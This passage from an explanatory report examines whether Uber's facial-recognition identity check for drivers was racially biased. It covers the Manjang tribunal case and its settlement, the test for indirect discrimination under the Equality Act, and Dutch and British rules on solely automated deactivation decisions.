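The choice affects how to interpret the 35 dismissals that the IWGB had linked to the check. If nine in ten workers belonged to the affected group, a fair check would produce 31 or 32 cases from that group, and a fivefold gap in wrongful dismissals would produce about 34. That difference is too small to detect with so few cases. If the group made up 73% of workers, a fair check would produce about 26 cases and a fivefold gap about 33, a difference large enough to notice. The union's cases were also not a random sample. They came from people who belonged to the union or sought its help, and a campaign about racism may have attracted some dismissed workers more than others.

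### The records that would settle it

Uber would need to measure how often the check rejected genuine account holders, separately for each ethnic group or skin type. In 10,000 checks per group, the invented rates above would produce about 50 wrongful rejections in one group and 250 in the other, a difference far too big to blame on chance. Counting the software's errors and the reviewers' errors separately would show whether the reviewers corrected the software's mistakes or added to them. Uber could then compare how many genuine account holders in each group lost their accounts, and for how long.

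It is hard to establish who was really the account holder, because Uber used the failed check itself as evidence that someone was not. Independent reviewers could compare a sample of failures with passports and other documents, without knowing what Uber had decided. Counting only successful appeals would miss people who never appealed. Uber would also need data on workers' ethnicity or skin type. It could ask for ethnicity in a voluntary survey, or have specialists grade skin type from photos, as Buolamwini and Gebru did.

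Uber published none of these breakdowns in its replies to the 2021 campaign. The one success rate it had given, "well over 99%" in its 2017 engineering post, predates the British check and combines all drivers. A pass rate that high could hide a serious disparity. If 80% of drivers failed 0.1% of their checks and the other 20% failed 2%, the overall pass rate would be about 99.5%.

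## What did tribunals and regulators decide?

No tribunal or regulator is known to have ruled on whether Uber's identity check discriminated by race. The IWGB's test case has no known outcome, and Uber settled with the courier Pa Edrissa Manjang before his claim reached trial. A Dutch court and the Dutch data protection regulator ruled against Uber over automated deactivations, but those rulings were about alleged fraud and low customer ratings.

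### The test for indirect discrimination

Section 19 of the Equality Act 2010 covers rules that look neutral but fall harder on one group. The employer doesn't need to have intended any harm. In a race case, a rule is unlawful if:

1. the employer applies it, or would apply it, to people of other races too (the Act calls it a "provision, criterion or practice");
2. it puts people of the claimant's race at a particular disadvantage compared with others;
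3. it puts the claimant at that disadvantage; and
4. the employer can't show that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

The claimant has to prove the rule and the disadvantage, and the employer has to prove the justification. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), older and ethnic-minority civil servants had passed a promotion exam less often than their colleagues, for unknown reasons. The Supreme Court held that claimants must show that a rule disadvantages their group and disadvantaged them too, but don't have to explain why it disadvantages the group. So a driver would need evidence that the check wrongly rejected people of his race more often, but would not need to know how Microsoft's software works. Uber held the best evidence of whether the check did this.

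The parties in Manjang's case disagreed even about what the rule was. Uber said it had never required anyone to undergo a computer check, because couriers could choose a human reviewer. This is a good answer to a complaint about the software alone, but a weaker one to a complaint about the whole process, because nobody could work without submitting a selfie for a person or software to check.

A claimant must show that the software's bias disadvantaged them personally. If Uber had closed a driver's account for an unrelated reason, that driver would lose even if the software were badly biased. Much of the argument over Manjang's claim was about whether he had been personally disadvantaged.

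On justification, Uber's aim of keeping unauthorised people off its accounts was obviously legitimate. It is harder to say whether Uber could have achieved this with less damage, for example by letting a rejected driver show a passport in person before it closed the account, and no tribunal has decided that question.

A win would also have given the IWGB less than it wanted, because a tribunal can award compensation and recommend steps that would help the claimant, but it can't order a company to scrap a practice for everyone.

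### The IWGB's test case

The union's anonymous driver, whom Uber deactivated on 14 April 2021, alleged race discrimination. Accounts differ on whether he filed the claim on 13 August 2021 or in early October, around the time of the strike.

August is the more plausible filing date because of the time limit. A worker normally has three months to bring a discrimination claim, plus extra time for conciliation through Acas, the state mediation service. With the maximum six weeks of conciliation, the driver's deadline would have been about 24 September. A claim filed in October would have been late unless he was complaining about something Uber did after April or the tribunal allowed him more time. The union probably publicised the case in October. IAPP's *Former Uber driver takes legal action over facial-recognition software*, a summary of The Guardian's report, describes the claim as already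 filed.

Neither the IWGB nor Uber appears to have announced how the case ended. The parties may have settled, the driver may have withdrawn his claim, or a tribunal may have decided it in a judgment that nobody has linked to the campaign. Such a judgment would be hard to find because the press did not name the driver.

### Why did Uber close Manjang's account?

Manjang, a Black man of African descent, had delivered for Uber Eats since November 2019. At 9:13pm on 30 April 2021, Uber emailed him to say it was suspending him permanently because he had shared his account. Shortly before midnight, Uber told him in another message that he had failed the face check. Manjang replied that he had not shared his account with anyone, and that "your algorithm by the looks of things is racist". He asked for a human to look at his photos.

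The next morning Uber cited "continued mismatches". A support agent named Ken assured Manjang that Uber would never discriminate, and upheld the deactivation. Uber also told Manjang that it had acted because he had been repeatedly flagged for improper use of the app.

Manjang claimed indirect race discrimination, harassment, and victimisation (treating someone badly because they have complained of discrimination). The ADCU and the EHRC, Britain's equality regulator, funded the case.

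Uber gave a different explanation in its November 2021 defence, which the Employment Tribunals summarised in their July 2022 judgment. Its records showed that Manjang had chosen computer verification for 36 of his 43 checks and passed them all. He had chosen human review for the other seven and failed once, on 1 December 2020. Uber asked him to register a substitute, and when he didn't, it recorded a first verification failure.

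Uber said it closed the account almost five months later because of unusual logins. On 28 and 29 April its systems detected four login attempts at times and places that suggested more than one person might be using the account. Uber also said no face check had failed that week, which would mean the messages about mismatches were wrong.

Uber blamed human error for this and for what followed. Support staff had no access to the face-check records, sent Manjang standard replies and failed to pass his complaint to the team that could have reviewed it. Uber later couldn't establish what review, if any, had taken place before Ken's message.

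Uber reopened Manjang's account on 16 September 2021. Its reviewers had not found the December selfie and decided that they couldn't confirm the failure. They later recovered the photo and concluded that, although it was dark, it "likely did match" his profile picture. Uber didn't tell him about the reopening, but argued that he must have known because he had gone online about half an hour later.

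These records weakened Manjang's original theory that the software had rejected him, but they don't show that the software was fair. If it wrongly rejected 2.5% of his selfies, the invented rate used earlier for darker-skinned couriers, he would have had about a 40% chance of passing 36 checks in a row. His lawyers also said the records left out selfies the app had told him to retake. Uber's witness, Carlo Bruschetti, replied that those photos were too unclear to check and did not count against a courier.

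Employment Tribunals' *Reconsideration* (2023) records that Uber later disclosed the rule that had closed the account, which Uber called "McFly". Uber deactivated an account if the courier had four suspicious logins, known as "Bounce" events, and had ever failed an identity check. Some of the detail emerged only in May 2023, when Uber's head of courier operations, David Tan, answered questions that Manjang had sent the previous October.

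If Uber described the rule correctly, four suspicious logins would trigger it only if the driver had also failed an earlier check. Manjang's only recorded failure was for a dark photo that probably did show him. Uber was apparently right that the software had not rejected his face, but a mistake by reviewers in the face check still contributed to him losing his account for four and a half months.

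### Why did the judge let the claim go ahead?

Uber asked the tribunal to strike out Manjang's claim, which would have ended it without a trial. A tribunal can do this if a claim has "no reasonable prospect of success". Failing that, Uber asked the tribunal to order Manjang to pay a deposit of up to £1,000 to continue, which it can do if a claim has "little reasonable prospect" of success. Uber argued that its records proved he had never failed a computer check, so a biased algorithm could not have caused his deactivation.

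Employment Judge Frazer refused both requests in July 2022. She called the face-check records "only one piece of the puzzle". Uber had produced no documents about the unusual logins, and both sides accepted that it had given Manjang the wrong reasons at the time. Frazer held that the tribunal needed full disclosure before it could decide causation. She also applied the long-standing principle that tribunals should strike out discrimination claims only in the clearest cases, because such claims depend heavily on their facts.

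Judge Frazer also let Manjang change his case to argue, as an alternative, that Uber's human checks were racially biased and that Uber had made him go through more checks than white couriers. This mattered because his only recorded failure had come from human reviewers. Uber objected that he was contradicting himself. Frazer answered that Uber had changed its explanation first, and Manjang had to respond to it.

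Uber appealed. In December 2022 a judge of the Employment Appeal Tribunal considered the papers and found it "virtually impossible" to form a fair view without all the evidence. He paused the appeals so that Uber could ask Frazer to reconsider, which it did, citing thirteen grounds.

Frazer heard the application in September 2023 and gave her decision on 16 October. Uber won on one point. Manjang could no longer claim that Uber's continuing failure to explain itself, including in a solicitors' letter of May 2022, was harassment or victimisation, because the law protects what parties write during litigation from such claims. Frazer confirmed the rest of her 2022 decision and allowed most of a further set of amendments. She also rejected Uber's argument that a deactivation could never be a "practice" under section 19.

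The reconsideration judgment describes the decision to deactivate Manjang's account as automated. Uber disputed that it was fully automated, because human reviewers had judged the December selfie. Frazer left for trial the question of how the software, the reviewers and the login data had combined to produce the decision.

### The settlement

Another judge had scheduled a 17-day hearing for November 2024, but it never took place because Manjang accepted a financial settlement from Uber, which the EHRC announced in March 2024. Neither side published the amount.

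Frazer decided only that Manjang's claim deserved a trial. Some press reports wrongly say that a tribunal found Uber's checks discriminatory. Frazer's judgments include statements that facial recognition disadvantages people from ethnic minorities, but these summarise the arguments of Manjang's lawyers. The settlement payment doesn't establish that the check was biased either, because a company may settle a claim it expects to win to avoid the cost and publicity of a long hearing.

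The settlement also removed the best chance of making Uber's figures public. In February 2022 Manjang's lawyers had asked for the pass rates of the computer and human checks, and for details of the reviewers' ethnic make-up and training. His barrister called Uber's reply "at best selective". The tribunal later ordered both sides to disclose documents by September 2023, but whatever Uber handed over has not become public. Witnesses would have had to answer questions about it at a trial.

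### When is a decision "solely automated"?

Frazer's tribunal could not rule on whether Uber had broken data protection law, which sets a different test from the Equality Act. A deactivation can breach data protection law because no human properly considered it, even if it had nothing to do with race.

The main rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applied in Britain when Uber introduced the check. It restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result. Losing an account that provides someone's income is significant enough for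 the rule to apply, so disputes are usually about whether a human was really involved.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in cases brought by drivers against Uber and a rival, Ola. Uber had deactivated one group of drivers for alleged fraud (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). Uber said its staff had reviewed the decisions, and a lower court had accepted this. But the appeal court found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", and therefore treated the decisions as solely automated (Turner, 2023).

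The drivers also wanted to know how Uber had reached its decisions. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), the court largely granted their requests for information about the companies' algorithms. It also held that Uber couldn't cite trade secrets to withhold what the drivers needed to understand the decisions (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

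Uber did not fully comply. That October, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, in a case about two drivers from the UK and Portugal, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*.

The Amsterdam ruling doesn't bind British courts, and it doesn't mean that Uber's face-check reviews were symbolic too. In the process Uber described to Frazer, the reviewers made the final decision on a mismatch. If they looked carefully and were free to disagree with the software, their reviews would be real human involvement, even if they sometimes made mistakes.

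The McFly rule is harder to defend on this ground because Uber has not shown that anyone considered in April whether to close Manjang's account. Reviewers had looked at one of his selfies in December, but they were judging the photo, not whether to dismiss him.

### The Dutch fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million for making fully automated decisions about drivers and not telling them enough about those decisions. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers. The Dutch authority handled it because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

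The decision covers events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's systems temporarily deactivated drivers they flagged for suspected fraud, and temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in those deactivations.

Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber denies ever having automated permanent deactivations. The company said that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that the fine was disproportionate because few drivers were affected. It had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. However, the regulator based the fine on Uber's turnover. PPC Land calculates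 in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) that the fine was about 1.85% of worldwide turnover in 2025, against a legal maximum of 4%.

The fine doesn't appear to concern the identity check. Neither regulator's summary mentions selfies or face checks. Sterling, who saw the decision for Reuters, gave two examples of suspected fraud: taking needless detours to raise fares and accepting trips without intending to complete them. The full decision could still discuss account sharing as another kind of fraud, but nothing in the published accounts suggests that it does.

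The fine also offers British workers little direct help. Britain left the EU's system of joint enforcement at the end of 2020, so British workers have to complain to the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office. It has made no known decision on Uber's face check.

### How has British law changed?

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since loosened Britain's rule, replacing its version of Article 22 from February 2026. Companies may now make most significant decisions by automated means without fitting one of the old exceptions, but they must tell people about such decisions and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a decision with only a token human review would still be solely automated.

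Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, which includes biometric data used to identify someone. Uber would therefore face tighter restrictions on closing an account solely because software had rejected a selfie than on closing one because of customer ratings.

Whether the stricter limits apply to a rule like McFly could depend on whether software or a person rejected the earlier selfie. If software rejected it, the later deactivation would rest partly on biometric data. If human reviewers rejected it by eye, as in Manjang's case, the stricter limits might not apply, because a photograph generally counts as biometric data only when someone processes it with special technical means. The courier would lose his account either way, but he might have less legal protection if a human made the original mistake.
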